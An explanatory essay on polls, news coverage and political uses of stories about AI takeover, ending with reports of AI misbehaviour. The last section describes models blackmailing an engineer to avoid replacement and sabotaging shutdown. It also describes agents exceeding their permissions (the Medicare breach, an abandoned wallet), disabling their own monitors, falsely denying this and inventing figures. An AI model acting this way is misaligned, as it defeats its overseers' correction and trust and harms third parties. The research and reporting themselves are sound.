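| decides about our death | −38 | −33 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 |

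The public leaned towards expecting to lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts leaned against it. Both groups leaned against expecting the destruction of humanity, the experts far more firmly. An average of −20 corresponds to the mildest "will not happen" answer on the scale.

Part of this gap may reflect uncertainty. The scale had no neutral option, so people with no opinion had to pick an answer, and many probably picked one near the middle. Those answers would bring the public's average for the destruction of humanity closer to zero even if few people seriously expected it. Across the survey's 71 statements, the public's averages did cover a narrower range than the experts'.

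The expert figures are also uncertain. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing researchers, who could pass the invitation on, so the sample was largely self-selected. Most of the experts worked in Germany. Each participant rated only 15 randomly chosen statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each statement. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so small differences in translation could also affect the comparison.

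The statements about politics and death come closest to describing rule by an AI. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was less likely to make political decisions, and they strongly disliked the idea. These Germans leaned towards expecting a loss of control but against expecting AI to make political decisions, which is odd if losing control means being ruled by a machine. They may have been thinking of something less organised, such as software that nobody can stop or correct. It is impossible to tell from the averages, because different people rated the statements about control and political decisions.

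A respondent might equally have taken "Decides about our death" to mean a hospital computer, an armed drone or an AI that rules the world. The statement doesn't mention the size of the population, and someone could say yes to all eight statements in the table without believing that AI would limit births.

### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026. At the time, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* also reported that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none.

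The first three groups add up to 63%. They include about 61% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 72% of those who voted for Kamala Harris, so the belief is not confined to one party. The same answers could also be reported as 37% seeing at least a significant risk, or 78% seeing any risk.

The title of the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) matches the poll answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes a judgement about risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes it as terror. A person can call a risk moderate without worrying about it, particularly if, like the students in Budapest, they think it is a century or more away.

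72news.ru seems to have mixed up two questions. It reports that 47.7% of Americans see such risks, but that figure matches the 48% who wanted to pause AI development, not the 63% who saw such risks. Its figures for Britain (50.8%), Canada (50.2%), France (48.3%) and Germany (45.1%) are probably also the shares who wanted a pause.

The poll also doesn't show what probabilities people have in mind when they choose words such as "moderate". If the five answers, from almost certain to none, stand for 95%, 50%, 20%, 2% and 0%, the average among those who gave one of them is about 37%. If they stand for 90%, 20%, 5%, 0.5% and 0%, the average is about 24%. Both readings are reasonable, and the answers don't favour either. For the same reason, the poll can't be compared directly with the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The researchers were estimating a probability, while the 17% in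 the poll is a share of people.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This is ten points more than in the Politico poll, but the difference may reflect the questions' wording rather than growing alarm, since someone can reasonably be concerned about a 1% chance of extinction without considering it a moderate risk. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

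Poll results depend on the options offered as much as on the wording of the question. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Someone with that view would have had to choose between pausing and continuing in the Politico poll, or say they didn't know. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, the option to pause also described AI as already good enough, and the option to continue mentioned important benefits. People may have been agreeing with these reasons as much as with the policies.

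In 2018, Kelley and colleagues tested the effect of defining "AI" on 1,300 Americans, before a larger survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Those who saw a definition gave much the same answers as those who didn't. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* lists the term's varied and shifting meaning among the main difficulties of opinion research, and a definition may matter more now that "AI" covers both chatbots and agents that work unsupervised for days.

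Poll questions about whether AI will destroy humanity also fail to identify people who expect AI to rule the world. Someone who expected an AI to take over, keep people alive and issue birth permits could truthfully tell Politico's pollsters that there was no risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll would count that person among the 7% who are least worried.

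## Use in news, campaigns and politics

Five days before Public First began polling Americans in September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. That warning may not explain the poll's results, since people may have held the same views a month earlier. Many accounts of how stories about AI affect politics have the same weakness. Someone watches a film or reads a scenario and later does something about AI, and a journalist connects the two. Better evidence of influence would be someone citing the story to explain a decision, a politician changing position after reading it, or a law that borrows an idea found nowhere else.

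### The Terminator problem

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Javorsky recalls that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk included a picture of a Terminator. Javorsky complains that people imagine a powerful AI as a scheming machine, although real AI systems have no malice. An AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, so these pictures misrepresent the risk.

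The institute has responded by sponsoring other stories. In its Worldbuilding Competition, teams from different fields describe futures with friendly AI. The Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which it runs with Hollywood, Health & Society and other organisations, awards prizes for television scripts in which AI treats people fairly. In the script that won the first contest, in 2022, a once-in-a-generation murder shakes a town where AI serves everyone equally.

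In some of these futures, machines govern more than they do in *The Terminator*. In one entry to the Worldbuilding Competition, a central AI manages the fair distribution of goods, and in another, artificial governance programs promote peace. Asimov's Machines have a similar role, and nobody in his story can overrule them. Whether a future ruled by AI is hopeful or frightening depends on whether people could still change the AI's decisions.

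The institute also still uses frightening stories. A guest on the podcast Catholic Futurist who worked with the institute describes its short film *Artificial Escalation*, in which China and the United States feel pressure to build AI into their nuclear command systems. The AI supplies recommendations while there is less and less time to decide. The plot doesn't need a superintelligence, because the danger comes from how the two governments choose to use fairly ordinary software.

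The contests show that writers can produce stories without a robot villain, but not that newspapers will print different pictures or that audiences will prefer the new stories, and a prize alone can't make either happen.

### A film at Camp David

Before President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", he saw plenty more to worry about after the film.

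That remark appears in a report by Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signing new AI order*, which describes many other things that had shaped Biden's views. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. He had questioned technology executives, scientists and civil society groups. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien link one of the order's priorities, labelling AI-generated material, to his worries about fakes, but they don't link any part of the order to the film.

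Other outlets claimed a stronger link. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible* went further, but the dates contradict it. Biden told civil society groups in San Francisco in June that AI was important and that they should take as long as they needed, and the film didn't open in American cinemas until July.

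Reed was there, so his account is decent evidence that the film added to Biden's concern, but not that it changed the order. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which would be a sensible response to the Entity but also to many mundane problems. Its other aims included protecting privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024). Donald Trump rescinded the order after returning to office.

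### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* on a podcast. One of his opening questions was "When will Skynet be fully operational?" (transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance appeared on the same podcast soon afterwards. He said he hadn't listened to Kokotajlo's interview but had read his "paper", evidently *AI 2027*, and was worried (Metacast transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*).

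Vance worried less about a ruling AI than about teenagers who prefer chatbots to other people, and about a world in which no bank account is secure and satellites stop working properly. He expected AI to make truck drivers safer and better paid.

Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, setting aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance didn't know, but said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He feared subjection to a foreign government that used AI as its instrument. He also hoped that Pope Leo XIV would offer moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was not fully equipped to provide.

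Vance certainly read *AI 2027*, but it is much harder to show that it changed his mind. In the scenario's race ending, fear of losing to China persuades the committee to keep using a suspect AI, so Vance could have read the story as a warning against his own argument about China. He had held that view of China for years, and Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, described it as axiomatic for him in 2024. Vance also suspected then that technology bosses who warned of "terrible safety dangers" would end up with rules that protected their own companies. Ten months later he was treating a pause as an open question, which may mean he took the danger more seriously. But Douthat had raised the idea, and Vance proposed no policy in response.

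By September 2026 Vance's language had become apocalyptic. In a podcast interview quoted in The Irish Times' *JD Vance says he is doing ‘God’s work’* (2026), he said he wouldn't be shocked if the antichrist were walking among us. Lotz (2026) summed up another of his remarks in the headline *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. He called an acquaintance's reliance on AI for marriage counselling "kind of satanic". That concern is close to his 2025 worry about teenagers and chatbots, and has little to do with machines taking over.

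### The autumn of 2026

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, came out in early 2026. It follows a father-to-be who tries to make sense of the dangers and promise of AI, mostly by talking to people who work on it. Viewers hear real people's arguments instead of watching a robot villain. The film's release months before the alarm of September doesn't show that it contributed to that alarm.

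Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On September 8 he posted on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

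Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He was more careful in interviews than in the most quoted line of his post. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported. He feared instead an AI that improved itself faster than people could supervise it.

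Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but agreed that current models do not pose that kind of threat. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an admission included in the standfirst of Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's figure is a personal forecast that runs to 2036, whereas Coxon was describing what colleagues thought could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability.

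Neither statement included a plot. The closest Coxon came was a prediction, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, that AI systems would soon "acquire real power and resources". Other writers supplied the missing steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Would AI Actually Kill All Humans?* cites both Coxon and Hubinger before ranking five scenarios, so their influence on this article is explicit. Its first entry is that nobody can know how a superintelligence would kill everyone, any more than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war. The writer calls this an "annoying catch-22" and ranks it least probable.

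The ranking runs from the vaguest scenario to the most precise, and supposedly from the least probable to the most. Under the conjunction rule, adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, but the ranking doesn't break this rule if the five scenarios are alternatives rather than fuller versions of the same event. Still, "some method nobody has thought of" covers an enormous number of possibilities. Its vagueness makes it unsatisfying to read and hard to test, but is no reason to think it unlikely.

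In October the sociologist Ellis Cashmore (2026) wrote in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that people imagine AI rising against them because they credit it with human emotions and drives. But he allowed that an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself, much as living things survive without consciously wanting to. This explains how AI could be dangerous without making it a villain, which is roughly what Javorsky had wanted from journalists.

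In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is only weak evidence against Vance's assumption that China would simply race ahead, because a government can take a danger seriously and still refuse to stop first.

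### Claims about population

Some prominent claims connect AI with a smaller human population, but few involve an AI that rules. In 2025 Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, predicted that the world's population could fall to about 100 million by 2300 because people who lose their work to AI will stop having children. His prediction involves no birth permits or population targets. Even without AI, birth rates as low as those in many countries today would eventually shrink the world's population to a similar size.

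Vance's concern is similar to Kak's but milder. He told Douthat that young people who don't date won't marry or start families, and that chatbots may make human company seem less satisfying. If he is right, AI could lower the birth rate as an unintended side effect, but that would not be population control, which is a deliberate policy. A government could respond by regulating chatbots or supporting parents.

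Coxon and Hubinger were talking about everyone dying, which would leave no population to manage. Headlines can easily blur these claims, since "AI will shrink humanity" would describe Kak's forecast, a massacre or a quota equally well. The differences matter for prevention, because better security at AI companies might stop a massacre but wouldn't help people who can't afford children.

### How often the news covers catastrophe

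Extinction gets less news coverage than a week like Coxon's suggests. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that mentioned AI. They kept those from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, and could download 42,853 of them. They used GPT-4o to find the articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The table gives the share of these that mentioned each kind of risk, and one article could mention several.

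| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control leading to war | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

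About one in fourteen of the articles that described a harm mentioned an existential risk. That is roughly 1,180 of all 42,853 articles, or just under 3%. Stories of an AI that governs people must be rarer still, because the existential category also covers extinction and nuclear war.

These numbers are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only moderately well, with an average F1 score of 0.60 (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). GPT-4o put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The researchers reported only the six categories in which it identified at least 70% of the cases. Missed cases and false alarms may partly cancel out. For example, if GPT-4o missed a quarter of the real mentions of existential risk and a third of the mentions it labelled were wrong,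 the true share would be 6.4%. A bigger problem may be that paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they wanted.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries and found that 20% of those in the United States mentioned AI safety, failures or limitations. That category includes both systems that are too powerful and systems that don't work properly, so the share of articles about catastrophe was much smaller. Within the category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction or losing control of civilisation, and left-leaning ones about chatbots with flimsy safeguards.

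The right-leaning outlets' most common concern, in 43% of their articles, was misuse by people. Their examples included governments that might "make AI woke" or remove conservative opinions from the internet. Left-leaning outlets worried about AI that pushes a far-right agenda. Both fears are about people controlling AI. The two studies cover the same period and probably many of the same articles, so they aren't independent evidence. That period ended before *AI 2027* was published and nearly two years before Coxon resigned, and the share of articles about catastrophe may well be higher now.

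The media scholar Paolo Bory and colleagues distinguish between "strong" and "weak" narratives of AI, a distinction that Tucker (2025) explains in *WHO and artificial intelligence*. A strong narrative presents AI as humanlike, conscious or superintelligent, or as a force so powerful that people must act urgently. The story of the machine that issues birth permits is an example. A weak narrative describes a particular use in a particular setting, such as a translation program, a voice assistant or software that helps to screen patients for tuberculosis. "Weak" refers to the narrowness of the system, not its importance.

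Tucker looked for both kinds of narrative in eight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024 on the future of health technology. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where the WHO used them to explain why the work was urgent. The rest of the text dealt with poor data, missing infrastructure, bias and unequal access. Similarly, headlines about Biden's order mentioned the Entity, while the order itself contained rules about testing, labelling and privacy.

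According to Tucker, public debate mostly repeats strong narratives. The news figures fit this claim poorly but don't refute it, because an article can present AI as a force that will transform everything without mentioning extinction. Strong and weak narratives are also becoming harder to tell apart. Coxon said that OpenAI's agents had broken into another organisation's systems on their own initiative. An engineer's report on that break-in would be a weak narrative about one system and one failure, but Coxon built a strong narrative on the same facts by presenting such events as "warning shots" on the way to superintelligence.

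### Whether stories of doom serve developers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats his earlier judgement that material like *AI 2027* is "practically marketing materials". An AI that could end the world must be extremely powerful, and investors like to own shares in powerful technology. Marcus accepts that the scenario could happen but thinks it far more likely that it won't. He also believes the White House takes its cues from popular podcasts that embraced *AI 2027* and wouldn't let him reply, and he hears many of the scenario's talking points in Washington. That doesn't by itself show that they came from *AI 2027*, because politicians had been talking about beating China at new technologies for years before it came out.

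In 2024, Vance suspected that if companies already leading in AI frightened Congress into acting quickly, the resulting rules might suit them and burden smaller competitors. This is plausible for rules that are expensive to follow, such as elaborate licensing, because a large company can spread the cost. The argument applies less well to Coxon's temporary ban on improving models. The ban would stop the leading companies from doing what they most want to do, although it would also protect their lead until it ended.

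Coxon's resignation counts against the claim that such warnings are advertising. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, whereas executives using warnings as marketing would sound more alarmed in public. An ordinary advertisement also wouldn't include Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for the product it is racing to build.

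This makes Coxon's sincerity hard to doubt, but a sincere warning can still raise a company's value. His prediction of systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight" would also work as advertising with little change. A better test of whom a warning serves is what its author asks for. A company that announces a dangerous technology and requests more money to build it safely benefits from being believed, while a company that accepts an enforceable limit gives up some freedom to act.

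Fear can also help developers without any deceit, by giving them a reason to build the thing they are afraid of. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic understand the danger very well and conclude that they must get there first, because nobody else will act responsibly. He also warned that companies use excessive fear of OpenAI and of China to justify moving faster. Each company that reasons this way makes the others' fears more reasonable.

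### The argument over vivid scenarios

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that scenarios are worth writing because people read them to the end, and because a danger feels more real to them in a story than in an abstract argument. *AI 2027* was published on a website and later read by the vice president, which supports at least his point about holding people's attention.

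On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo argues that many plans for dealing with AI turn out not to work once someone thinks through in detail how they would be carried out and what would happen next. He says people who expect society to muddle through should have to describe how that would happen. On this view, a scenario is useful even if the public never reads it. Javorsky similarly argues that people can't prevent a risk or steer towards a good future unless they can imagine it.

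The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, about scenarios as a method of both "truth-seeking and advocacy", and she would like to see a wider variety of them. The two aims can conflict, because a writer looking for the truth should follow a plot wherever it leads, even if readers don't come away with the worry an advocate wants them to have. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend its slowdown ending, but a reader who has just finished both endings will probably prefer that one.

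Douthat's two interviews show a benefit and a drawback of a shared reference. With Kokotajlo, listeners could tell within seconds from the word "Skynet" what kind of danger the interview was about. With Vance, Douthat used the same word to name the scenario he was not asking about, perhaps so that Vance could discuss losing control of AI without seeming to discuss a film. Once a film has become the standard picture of a danger, people who want to be taken seriously have to begin by distancing themselves from it.

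Vague warnings also risk ridicule. The Homeland Security News Wire article calls many scenarios "fantastical", but it is equally critical of people who decline to give one. Campaigners risk sounding like novelists if they describe the killer virus and evasive if they won't. It might help to show which steps of the story are well supported and which are only illustrations, though this would make the story less exciting.

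The objection that stories of doom neglect human decisions is harder to answer. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* makes it against both optimists and pessimists. House fires seem a minor problem today only because people set up fire brigades and wrote building codes. The effects of AI will likewise depend on dull choices about taxes, housing and pensions. American pensions, for instance, rely on wage taxes, so they could run short even if AI made the country richer. The article criticises Vance for avoiding such choices. He had reassured Douthat that cash machines didn't put bank tellers out of work, but the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half.

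This criticism applies only partly to *AI 2027*, because its plot depends on a committee vote and on officials who decide how much to trust a machine. It applies fully to the birth-permit story, which usually opens with the AI already in charge, when it is too late for a company, a voter or a government to choose differently.

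## What AI systems have done, and whether stories influence them

The birth-permit story starts after an AI has taken power. Before that, an AI would probably disobey an instruction or hide something from its supervisors. Real AI systems have now done both, in staged tests and in ordinary work.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a made-up company. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Willison quotes Anthropic's report that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

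Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. It gave them harmless business goals, and either threatened to replace them or had the company change direction in a way that conflicted with those goals. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goal, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic's later *Teaching Claude why* gives the highest blackmail rate as 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

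In one version of the scenario, a model had the goal of serving American interests, and an executive called Kyle was about to wipe it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer and more technical account of Anthropic's follow-up research, reproduces some of the reasoning that models wrote before blackmailing him. One model called the threat "an ethical gray area" but went ahead, reasoning that it couldn't serve American interests if it no longer existed. It was applying to itself the usual argument for why an AI would resist shutdown.

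One objection is that the tests were contrived. Anthropic invented the company, the affair and the deadline, and arranged them so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to save itself. In a real office, the inbox would hold thousands of dull messages, and the model would have several people to complain to. So the 96% doesn't estimate how often an AI system would blackmail someone in a real office. The objection is a weaker reason to ignore the result, since the model could also have done nothing, and its developer had trained it to be harmless. But a model might also have noticed how much the setup resembled a thriller and continued the story, and Anthropic came to believe something close to this.

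Other tests used much less dramatic scenarios. In May 2025 the safety firm Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems, with nothing else at stake. It warned them that their machine might shut down before they had finished, and told them to allow it. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reported that three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown and carried on with the problems. In 100 runs each, codex-mini did so 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. The models from Google, xAI and Anthropic always complied.

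### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27 about agents communicating through an improvised message board, but that the staff on call decided the test could continue. After the attack OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models had done things nobody had authorised. By mid-October it had described 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found out about them months later.

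In June, one OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the portal had refused its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal held national totals, not medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government's systems didn't detect the breach, and OpenAI, which learned of it in August, didn't notify the government until September 10. In November, Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that Australia would set up an AI regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

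In two other cases, the agents' written reasoning addressed whether they were allowed to proceed. Forlini describes a model that downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission, after reasoning several times about whether this was ethical. Another found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to make a payment that its task required, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

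In October, two OpenAI agents disabled systems that the company uses to monitor them. One had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. Later, while repairing some software, it took that instruction as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

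The false denial would fit easily into a film, as would the agents that exchanged messages without their developers' knowledge, much as copies of Agent-4 do in *AI 2027*. The case closest to these stories appears in Martin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. An unreleased model added instructions to the notes it kept for itself. In those notes, it described itself as "freed" from the restrictions on other chatbots and under no obligation to obey companies or governments. OpenAI found 27 affected notes.

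The agents' apparent aims don't fit the stories. They were to get a spending figure, finish a repair or get a working copy of some code. As far as these reports show, none of the agents was trying to govern anyone or had a plan that went beyond its task. In another of Martin's cases, a model used a programming key without permission to look for some figures, couldn't find them and made them up.

People could also contain the damage. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. It can still retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. None of these incidents counts as loss of control under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. But OpenAI took months to notice many of them, and an agent with a more harmful goal could have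 used that time.

### From current agents to a superintelligence

Some of these failures might disappear as systems improve. An agent that treats "don't send messages" as permission to disable a security alert has misunderstood the instruction, or has acted as though it had. A more capable system might understand what people meant. But it might also give their intent no more weight than today's agents do, and be better at achieving its goals against their wishes.

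Tests on weak systems can't settle which of these will happen, because even a model that would seize power if it could has good reason to behave well while it has no chance of succeeding. It is also a mistake to treat every act of disobedience as a small takeover. The agent in the Medicare case got past a refusal in order to find some numbers, which is very different from seeking control of the health service.

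Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its agents' work the incident reports represent. Nineteen cases could come from ten thousand tasks or ten billion. OpenAI warned that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The reports also include only behaviour that somebody noticed, so a drop in their number next year could mean either that the agents were misbehaving less or that they were hiding it better.

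In the hospital and wallet cases, OpenAI could read the agents' doubts because the agents had written them down. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may leave out or disguise such reasoning. It adds that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals, tools or conflicting instructions. A superintelligence that ruled the world would operate under all of these conditions for years.

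### How a model could learn a part

The model that described itself as "freed" wrote in a style that people have used for rebellious machines for decades, and it could have picked this up from its training text. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different characters talk and act. For example, if an AI in a story has just found out that it will be shut down, the next page probably won't show it willingly switching itself off.

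After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further to write as one particular character, a helpful assistant. This second stage, called post-training, doesn't erase the other characters. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model may behave the way its pretraining data suggests an AI would.

A simplified formula shows how this could matter. Imagine that the model knows only two characters, a helpful assistant and a film villain, and that the situation determines how strongly it leans towards each. The chance of blackmail is then

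P(assistant) × P(blackmail | assistant) + P(villain) × P(blackmail | villain).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the assistant would blackmail someone 1% of the time and the villain 80% of the time. If the model gives 90% of the weight to the assistant and 10% to the villain, the chance of blackmail is about 9%. If the emails read like a thriller and the two have equal weight, it is about 40%. Training on more stories about villains could raise the villain's weight, while post-training or stories about decent machines could lower it.

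The idea that stories about hostile AI could make AI hostile is known as "self-fulfilling misalignment". Such stories might influence a model more than crime novels, which also contain plenty of blackmail, because developers tell the model that it is an AI. Text about how AIs behave therefore describes, in a sense, the role it has to play.

### Anthropic's explanation

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues compared three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. The behaviour might have carried over from training in other skills. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining.

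They think a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations that didn't involve using tools such as email. In the blackmail test, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in that story probably would.

Part of their evidence comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. One would expect this if safety training had attached good behaviour to a particular character, though the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

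They also trained a model on stories about an AI that follows Claude's "constitution", a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model then misbehaved much less often in the tests. The stories totaled 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a hundred novels.

Finally, they tested whether further training with rewards would undo such improvements, and it didn't. This result makes it less likely that rewards for harmlessness had caused the blackmail, but it is weaker evidence about spillover from other skills, because the experiment rewarded only harmlessness.

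Anthropic tried several ways of closing the gap. In the table, "three tests" means the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Measured in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | Three tests | 22% | 3% |
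| Nearly three times as many of those examples | Three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, plus positive stories | Blackmail test | 65% | 19% |

Showing the model examples of good behaviour helped much more when the examples included the reasons for it. The most efficient material was a set of conversations, not fiction, in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

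Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. However, Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in general for those two models. Later models may also have been trained on text about the test, which became famous. To rule this out, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test.

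The researchers can't rule out that Claude would still do serious harm in some situations, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also aren't sure what makes the stories work. They wrote many of them to show an AI with good "mental health", such as one that stays calm in difficult conversations, but they concede that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work too.

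The press concentrated on fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) overstates the research in its title. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't compare science fiction with news reports, research papers or arguments on internet forums. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed the behaviour by training on fictional AIs that face the same kinds of dilemma and choose better. This mixes up the positive stories, which were about other things, with the imitations of the test.

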